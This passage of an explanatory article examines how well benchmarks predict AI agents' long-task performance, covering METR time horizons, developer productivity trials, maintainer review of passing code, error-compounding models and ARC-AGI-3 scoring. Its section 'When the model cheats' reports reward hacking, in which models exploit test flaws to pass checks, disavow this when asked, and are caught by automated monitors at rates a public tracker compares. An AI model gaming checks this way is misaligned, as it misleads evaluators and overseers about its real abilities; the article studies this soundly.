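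The crowded set of tools may also explain some of the mismatch. When Li, Ming and colleagues ran the same tasks with only the relevant tools available, the scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the static averages, compared with 0.46 for the crowded set. The sample is so small that the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with static tests predicting agentic work better when someone has already narrowed the agent's choices.

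These results are compatible with the strong link between GPQA scores and METR's time horizons. That link covered several generations of models, while all ten models here came out in 2025, and tests agree less among models of similar age. The static tests also measured how well models handle long texts, so the study doesn't show how well GPQA or ARC-AGI-2 would have predicted the same agentic scores.

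### Abilities that appear once developers train for them

Even if short tests leave out an ability, models may already have it or may soon gain it. Yao's text adventures are an early example of models gaining an ability they lacked. Letting the model reason in words before each move helped it use what it had learned from ordinary text. Yao thinks the same recipe, combined with reinforcement learning, now works for tasks as different as software engineering and operating a computer with a mouse. The recipe also solves harder benchmarks sooner and sooner after they appear.

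Burnham counts several sudden jumps of this kind. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to handle many language tasks. Reasoning models later saturated some mathematics benchmarks, and then coding agents began to work. Adamczewski expected MirrorCode to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before Epoch AI released it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, still far above GPT-5.6's result two months earlier.

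Models can also quickly get better at admitting ignorance. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its hallucination rate was 38 points lower. But in the news site's own informal fact-checking trial, the new model verified only about a quarter of the statements, even fewer than its predecessor. Fact-checking requires more than admitting ignorance but seems to depend on it, and the large gain on the hallucination test did not bring a gain in this trial.

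Sutskever would not be surprised, since the first student prepares by adding practice for each weakness. Patel saw two ways forward. Developers can keep widening the range of practice tasks, or look for a training method that makes practice on one task improve performance on others. Widening the range may be enough for common jobs. Burnham observes that coding agents are useful even on work that doesn't resemble any public benchmark, perhaps because developers train them on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. An employer with an unusual job would benefit much more from the new training method.

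Practice also requires a way to tell success from failure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research cover only work whose success is easy to check. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his co-authors call these first results and plan to repeat the test regularly with better models and harnesses, which is necessary to show that the gap is growing and not just that it exists.

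If this view is right, the missing abilities will not all arrive together. Developers can automatically reward an agent for noticing that its last change broke a test, so they can give it almost unlimited practice. Rewarding it for choosing a research question worth a month's work is much harder, because someone has to judge the choice, perhaps only after the month is over. Which abilities arrive first would then depend on how easily someone can check the work rather than how long the work takes.

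## The view that benchmarks of long tasks mislead too

If models improve fastest at work that is easy to check, a longer test will not show how well they do at work that is hard to check. Hidden tests still determine whether an agent that spends a week on a program passes or fails. People who hold the third view therefore trust only results that the eventual users of the work have judged.

Suppose the agent fixes the online shop's double charges and passes every hidden check. The engineer who maintains the code then finds that the agent copied the payment routine into three files, explained nothing and wrote no test to catch the bug if it returns. The engineer sends the fix back, but the benchmark has already counted it as a success.

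METR admits that much of this applies to its own tasks, which it calls much "cleaner" than real paid work. Its researchers have also done much of the work to measure the difference, starting with a trial whose result surprised them.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 programmers who worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

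Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 jobs took two hours each on average. Because the programmers defined the jobs before the coin toss, writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not make AI seem more useful, as it could in earlier studies that counted output.

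The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings than the programmers did, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, and the models missed conventions that nobody had written down. The models' output was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most reported making major changes to AI-written code. Several of these explanations would not apply to a small new project or to a programmer working in unfamiliar code, so the researchers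 warn against generalising.

The result was hard to reconcile with METR's own benchmark, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. Many of the jobs in the trial took about that long, yet the model did not save the programmers time.

The programmers in the trial had used the tools for many hours and still misjudged whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down, even though they were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest. People's own reports of whether AI helps them are therefore much weaker evidence than timings of their work or inspections of it by someone else.

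### Code that passes its tests and still gets sent back

In August 2025, METR looked for an explanation by giving an autonomous agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 jobs from two of the trial's projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had needed 1.3 hours per job on average. A program checked the agent's work using tests that came with the human solutions, which the agent had not seen. The agent passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points, roughly as expected from its time horizon.

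METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's solutions and asked whether the project could accept each one without substantial extra work. The answer was no for all 15. Each had at least three of these five kinds of defect:

| Defect | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
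| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, the defects were about as common in passing solutions as in failing ones. But METR estimated that a person could make a passing solution acceptable in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job.

Four passing solutions is a very small sample, however. If projects would accept half of all such solutions, four rejections in a row would happen one time in 16. Also, METR's staff made the judgements rather than the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than much other software.

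A larger review by METR (2026), published in March, dealt with several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for the reviewers' inconsistency. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted rate was 50%.

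Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, or 35 points without the adjustment. Maintainers rejected some solutions for their style and others because they broke another part of the program or did not fix the reported fault.

The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed solutions, covering 27 faults, and found this mistake for only one fault. The automatic score was therefore too high far more often than too low.

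The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions could remove many of the defects. It concludes that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real faults without help.

Company records suggest that people spend a lot of time on the remaining checking. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed data from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, the amount of code rose by 30% and the number of proposed changes by 23%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The number of completed tasks and features did not change significantly. The share of proposed changes that reviewers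 wanted corrected nearly doubled, and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review took 10.48 days, up from 7.03. Because companies chose when to adopt agents, the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial would be.

### Timing people who no longer want to work without AI

METR began a second speed experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

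The researchers think the true saving was probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and jobs that AI helped most. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI.

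Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour jobs, and AI cuts four of them to half an hour each but makes no difference to the other six. The total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the programmer keeps those four jobs out of the experiment, the results will show no saving.

Agents also make working time harder to define, since a programmer can start a second task while an agent works on the first. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the setting. Its overall estimate was 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

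In November 2026, METR tried a design in which participants could not hold back tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same machine-learning program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

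The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI. It also covers only one task, whose outcome is a running time that a program can measure. METR avoided the selection problem partly by going back to the kind of task that critics distrust.

The same difficulty came up when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. In informal polls, staff had put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't easily assess the remaining evidence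 because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### When the model cheats

An agent can also pass an automatic check without doing the task by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described increasingly clear examples from several developers' models, which disavowed such strategies when asked. The AI security company Gray Swan says models often learn this behavior in training, when developers reward them for passing a check.

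Testers who discover cheating must decide how to score it, and the decision can matter more than anything the model did honestly. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
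|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, which suggests a horizon shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the tester leaves out the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon is about 16 hours.

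Each rule for scoring cheating also has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving it out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could have solved honestly and tasks it couldn't. Leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

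The choice affects how the models rank as well as the size of the number. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The other two estimates would put it far ahead of both. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

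Cheating also brings human judgement back into a supposedly automatic test. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them. Some cheating will still escape notice, so the UK's AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found several cases of cheating when it searched the records of its own agent tests.

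In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares how often models cheat across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Differences that large could easily distort a benchmark. Suppose two models can each solve 40 of 100 tasks without cheating. If one cheats on 0.8% of the remaining 60 and the other on 50.9%, and the grader never notices, the first will score about 40 and the second about 71. Real benchmarks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, and not every attempt works.

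Cheating rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit research group Center for AI Safety. One of CheatBench's makers says that instructing a model to do its own work can help reduce cheating. Human grading doesn't entirely remove the problem, since the group first noticed such shortcuts in its Remote Labor Index, where people judge freelance projects.

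### Why automatic scores may still be useful

The usual reply to the third view is that a test can overstate every model's ability and still rank them correctly. METR says that its review of SWE-bench solutions is no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. If maintainers rejected half of every model's passing solutions, all the scores would halve and the ranking would not change.

Counting unusable work as success would distort the length of time horizons much more than the ranking of models. If people rejected half of the passing work at every task length, the share of usable work could never exceed 50%, even on tasks where the model always passed the tests, so the model would have no 50% horizon. In practice, people may reject less of the work on short tasks, so a horizon might still exist but be much shorter.

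Human grading also has serious problems. The maintainers rejected 32% of solutions that their own projects had accepted, which suggests that grades depend heavily on the reviewer. Human grading is also slow. When METR published that review, the newest model in it was more than five months old. One of METR's time-horizon evaluations involves about 1,000 attempts, so if an expert needed half an hour to judge each, grading a single model would take about 500 hours.

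The gap between automatic and human judgement may also be narrowing for some kinds of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public contest. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of their ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. The apparent gains from the two weakest models turned out to be random noise, so the automatic measurement needed care too. Models still lagged on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, for example, they did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

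The reply works only if the tests overstate all models' abilities by similar amounts, and METR's review of SWE-bench solutions gives some reason to doubt that they do. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the test score rose but the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly changed, because many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Acceptance rates also seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this was weak and largely disappeared when METR included only the leading model at each date.

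How much this matters depends on the gap between two models' pass rates. Suppose one model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept half of its passing work, so 30% of its attempts are usable. A second model that passes 55% would overtake it if maintainers accepted 65% of its passing work, because about 36% of its attempts would be usable. A model that passes 25% could not catch up even if maintainers accepted all of its passing work.

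Human reviewers would also struggle to separate the two close rivals. METR's maintainers judged about 60 passing solutions from each of the newer models. With a sample of that size, an acceptance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Telling 50% from 65% with reasonable confidence would take well over a hundred solutions from each model.

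## Do long tasks fail through accumulated small errors?

The three views first disagree about what a long task consists of. If a day's work is a chain of short steps, an agent's accuracy on single steps predicts its success on the whole chain, and short tests keep much of their value. If long tasks also fail in ways that don't show up in any single step, testers have to measure something else.

### The arithmetic of a chain

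Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, however the earlier steps went, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability:

```
success = pⁿ
```

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

```
n = ln 0.5 / ln p
```

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Expected errors on a 198-question test |
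|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 20 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 0.02 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible, although people often cite it to show that even a small error rate eventually ruins long work. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can work about ten times as long. Near the top of a test, that improvement hardly shows, because going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score. The feasible length can even double at a steady pace while the gains in accuracy shrink. Tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps require accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, respectively.

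The last column of the table shows why existing short tests are hard to use for predicting long work. The leading models have little room left to improve on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. A model with 99% accuracy would get a perfect score on a test that size about one time in seven, and a model with 99.9% accuracy about four times in five, although the second could handle chains ten times as long. Telling them apart reliably would take a thousand or more questions, all with correct answer keys, and about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be faulty. Even if the chain model is right, a test that predicts long work would need to be much larger than the commonly quoted ones and have fewer faulty questions. Its questions would also have to resemble the steps of the job.

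### An agent with a half-life

Real tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so Toby Ord of the University of Oxford assumed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. The agent's chance of success then declines as tasks get longer, just as a sample's radioactivity declines over time, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

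For an agent with a half-life of T, the chance of completing a task that takes people time t is:

```
success = 0.5^(t/T)
```

With a half-life of 16 hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. On the old seven-month doubling trend, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

Ord's half-life model predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. METR measured 59 minutes and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about four, which is at the low end of the usual four to six. Agents therefore seem to do worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than the model predicts. However, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that corrections might lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their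 80% horizons by about 20%, although no change at all is also possible. Both corrections together would reduce a ratio of five to 2.9, close to Ord's prediction. The ratio can't be calculated for some of the newest models. METR gave no 80% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. Its extra number, k, sets how the failure rate changes over time. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the rate falls the longer an agent goes without failing. Hamilton's estimates of k for the leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

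The change matters most when the work requires high reliability. With k at 0.6, the agent with a 16-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours instead of 5.2, and a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon can be twenty times longer on one than on the other. Neither curve therefore gives a trustworthy figure for 99% reliability.

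### Why the curve doesn't show when agents fail

An agent's failure rate across a collection of tasks can appear to fall over time even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Across the whole collection, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at 40 minutes and 50% of the time at three hours, which is 4.5 times as long. The rate appears to fall because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so its successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

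*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the problem is general. If a model's 50% horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with failure rates that fall or stay constant within each task, and also with rates that rise if the tasks differ enough from one another. The ratio was at least four for nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which pattern is correct.

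Repeated attempts give better evidence of whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task of the same kind once. In the mixed collection above, both happen 58% of the time. Passing the short task twice is more likely than passing the long one once if the rate rises, and less likely if it falls. Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. The results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in the older data and for nine out of ten in the newer data. When Zhao limited the newer data to tasks on which METR had timed people directly, the results no longer pointed to a rising rate for any model.

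If early mistakes cause later ones, the rate should rise. But the test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, and METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. The rate would also rise if tasks became harder for agents faster than they became longer for people. Correlated runs could also produce a rising rate, for example if a server fault affected several attempts launched together.

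### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge, so they could vary its length directly. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. For example, if "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the total after those two words is −18.

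In the main experiment, the models answered without reasoning first. Five of the seven were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Per-turn accuracy fell over the run, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

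To find the cause of the decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers in the record. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they also got worse when it did. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A likely reason for it is that language models learn to continue a text consistently with what came before, so mistakes in the record make further mistakes more likely. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

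Reasoning models did not show this effect. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that don't reason, deleting old turns from the record helped, but telling them to check their work did not completely solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single answer. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the simple formula held, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. The eighteenfold difference in length would then come from a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too small for a test of a few hundred questions to detect.

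Adding numbers is very different from repairing an online shop, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. They also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including one that involves shopping on a simulated website.

### Longer tasks that are also harder

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used their HORIZON benchmark to test AI agents on progressively longer tasks in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. Success rates fell steeply in all four. The robot arms had to move coloured cubes, and as the researchers lengthened these tasks in three stages, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, then 26% and finally 7%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%.

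Equally reliable, independent steps can't easily explain such a steep fall. If a model succeeds 93% of the time on the shortest tasks, the formula predicts 7% success on the longest only if they have about 34 times as many steps, but the researchers report steep falls after minimal lengthening. Combining jobs can make each one harder, because the arm must avoid knocking over one stack while building another. The model also couldn't recover from mistakes, because it had to write its entire plan, including where each gripper should move, before the simulator carried it out. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that can look at the table after each move. They also come from only three runs, which differed widely at the middle lengths.

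In the website tasks, some agents repeated their mistakes even though they could see the results of their actions. One agent read that its latest cancelled order came to $365.42, the figure it needed to report. It left the page without reporting it, opened the video games category, returned to its orders and left again, continuing this way until it reached the 60-step limit. No single click was difficult, and a question about the order total would not have revealed the problem.

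*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of office and technical work, gave a different result. It tested models on 108 tasks using 32 applications. In one task, the agent collects students' programs from an email inbox, runs each one and enters a grade in the course software. The researchers divided the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns the models took. The shortest group was generally the easiest, but the medium and long groups did not differ significantly in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored higher on the longest tasks than on the medium ones.

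Length could still hurt performance despite that result, because the groups reflect how long the models worked rather than how many steps the tasks required. A task that models gave up on early would count as short. The researchers suspect that models often stopped before they had explored enough. Stopping early differs from making a mistake at one of many steps, and longer tasks don't necessarily make models more likely to do it.

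Repeated runs also suggest that the failures are not random slips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 38.6% of its attempts. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have passed about 6% of the tasks all three times and 77% at least once. The actual figures were 20% and 52%. It failed about half of the tasks every time, which suggests that something about those tasks caused the failures. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in METR's data.

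### Comparing a long run with its parts

A low success rate on long tasks is compatible with several explanations, and Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate them. Suppose a job consists of four repairs to a program. Testers first run the agent on each repair separately, starting from code in which all the earlier repairs are correct. If it succeeds 80% of the time on each, the chain model predicts 0.8⁴, or 41%, for the whole job. Testers then let the same agent do the whole job from start to finish and compare the results:

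```
residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)
```

If the agent completes the whole job only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A residual near zero would mean that compounding alone is enough to explain the result. A positive residual means the agent does worse than compounding alone would predict, perhaps because its own earlier changes get in the way. A negative one means it does better, perhaps because it recovers from mistakes. To find the cause, testers would still have to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's record between repairs.

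Peng and colleagues found no study that carried out the whole procedure, but some had done part of it. ChainSWE, a benchmark with 100 chains of software bugs, tested agents on each bug under two conditions. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they started from code they had already changed themselves. Almost half of the later failures in the second condition were on bugs the same agents had fixed in the first.

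Most of the 22-point fall could occur even if long work brought no problems of its own. The chains have about three bugs each. If any failure ruined everything after it, agents with an accuracy of 58.9% per bug would fix 58.9% of first bugs, 34.7% of second bugs and 20.4% of third bugs. The average would be 38%, close to the 36.5% they achieved. Real bugs in the same project rarely depend on one another so completely, so long work likely adds some difficulty, but the comparison alone can't show how much.

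SWE-Milestone, which covers larger pieces of development, reports an even bigger gap. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, while the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38%. Here too, nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the full run.

The method has practical limits. A clean starting point can give away part of the solution, because it shows the agent what someone else decided to build. Testers can also divide the same job into stages in different ways, and whether the residual is positive or negative may depend on the division. Peng and colleagues would report a firm conclusion only if the sign stayed the same across all reasonable divisions chosen in advance. The method also works best where a program can check each stage, which again favours software.

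### Recovery against error feedback

The simple formula ignores an agent's ability to fix its own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage. Its 50% length then rises from 7 steps to 69, as if its accuracy had risen to 99%. Single-shot tests largely fail to measure this ability.

Error feedback, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, has the opposite effect from recovery, but it too matters only when the work can survive a mistake. It can't cause the first mistake in a run, so it doesn't change the success rate of a task that a single mistake ruins. For a long task, we therefore need to know what an agent usually does after its first mistake.

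Agents recover from some mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7's nearly flawless reconstruction of the gotree toolkit would be hard to explain if every mistake did lasting damage. Every model in the Tool Decathlon sometimes used a tool incorrectly, but models that did so more often did not have significantly lower success rates. An error message may even help by showing the agent how the tool works. However, most models did worse in runs that contained tool-use errors, perhaps because harder tasks cause more of them.

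Recovery probably depends on whether anything reveals the mistake. In the running-total task, the model had no sign that its sum was wrong. In the online shop, the agent would learn from a failed check that its repair had broken the refund page, but it would see no error message if it had misunderstood which customers were complaining. If so, compounding errors should be a smaller problem in well-tested software than in work such as market research, where a wrong assumption in the first hour can shape the whole report.

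People may recover from mistakes better than agents do. In METR's data, human success was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would reduce it to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. Hamilton's estimate of k was 0.37 for people, lower than for any of the leading models. But these figures combine people of different ability, and a mixture of strong and weak engineers would produce the same kind of curve even if none of them corrected a mistake.

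The evidence supports the chain model as a baseline but not as a full description of long work. Small gains in accuracy can greatly extend what an agent can do, even if it sometimes recovers from errors. Experiments give good support to the claim that one error makes later errors more likely in models that answer without reasoning. There is much less support for this claim in reasoning models, which include all of today's leading models. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025, and HORIZON used GPT-5-mini, which was not the strongest model even then, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. Chen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

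Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly and planting errors along the way. For example, a tester could give an agent a half-finished repair of the shop's payment code that already contains one wrong change, and see whether the agent finds the change or builds on it. This test might take an hour rather than a day, and it would isolate the agent's ability to catch an existing error, which exam questions and final pass rates don't.

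## Does the score belong to the model or to the software around it?

An agent's harness affects what it can remember of its earlier steps, which can change its score as much as a new generation of model does. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Like ARC-AGI-2, it relies only on core knowledge, but the player has to act to learn anything. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another.

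### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. The foundation has published 25 of them, tests commercial models on another 55, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels that build on one another.

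The model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to send its next move. It has to discover the rules and even what counts as winning.

The makers wanted to test four abilities. Exploration means acting to get information. Modelling means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out which outcome to aim for. Planning and execution means finding a route to that outcome and changing it when something unexpected happens. ARC-AGI-2 mainly tests modelling.

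### Scoring by the number of moves

A model gets no credit for a level that it doesn't finish. For a finished level, its score depends on how many actions it took compared with people:

```
level score = (human actions / model actions)²
```

The human figure is the median among the people who completed the level. If that median is 10 actions and the model needs 100, the ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1%. With 20 actions, the model would score 25%. A cap of 115% limits the credit for beating the human figure, and later levels count for more than early ones. Only actions that affect the game count, so the model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

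Squaring the ratio stops a program from earning much credit by trying everything, but it also makes middling scores hard to interpret. A model gets 25% if it finishes every level with twice the human number of actions, or if it matches people on levels that carry a quarter of the weight and fails the rest. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. On a level that takes people 10 actions, a model that hasn't finished after 50 is stopped and scores nothing.

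*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. The claim that humans score 100% means only that every game met this threshold, as with ARC-AGI-2. On the public games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

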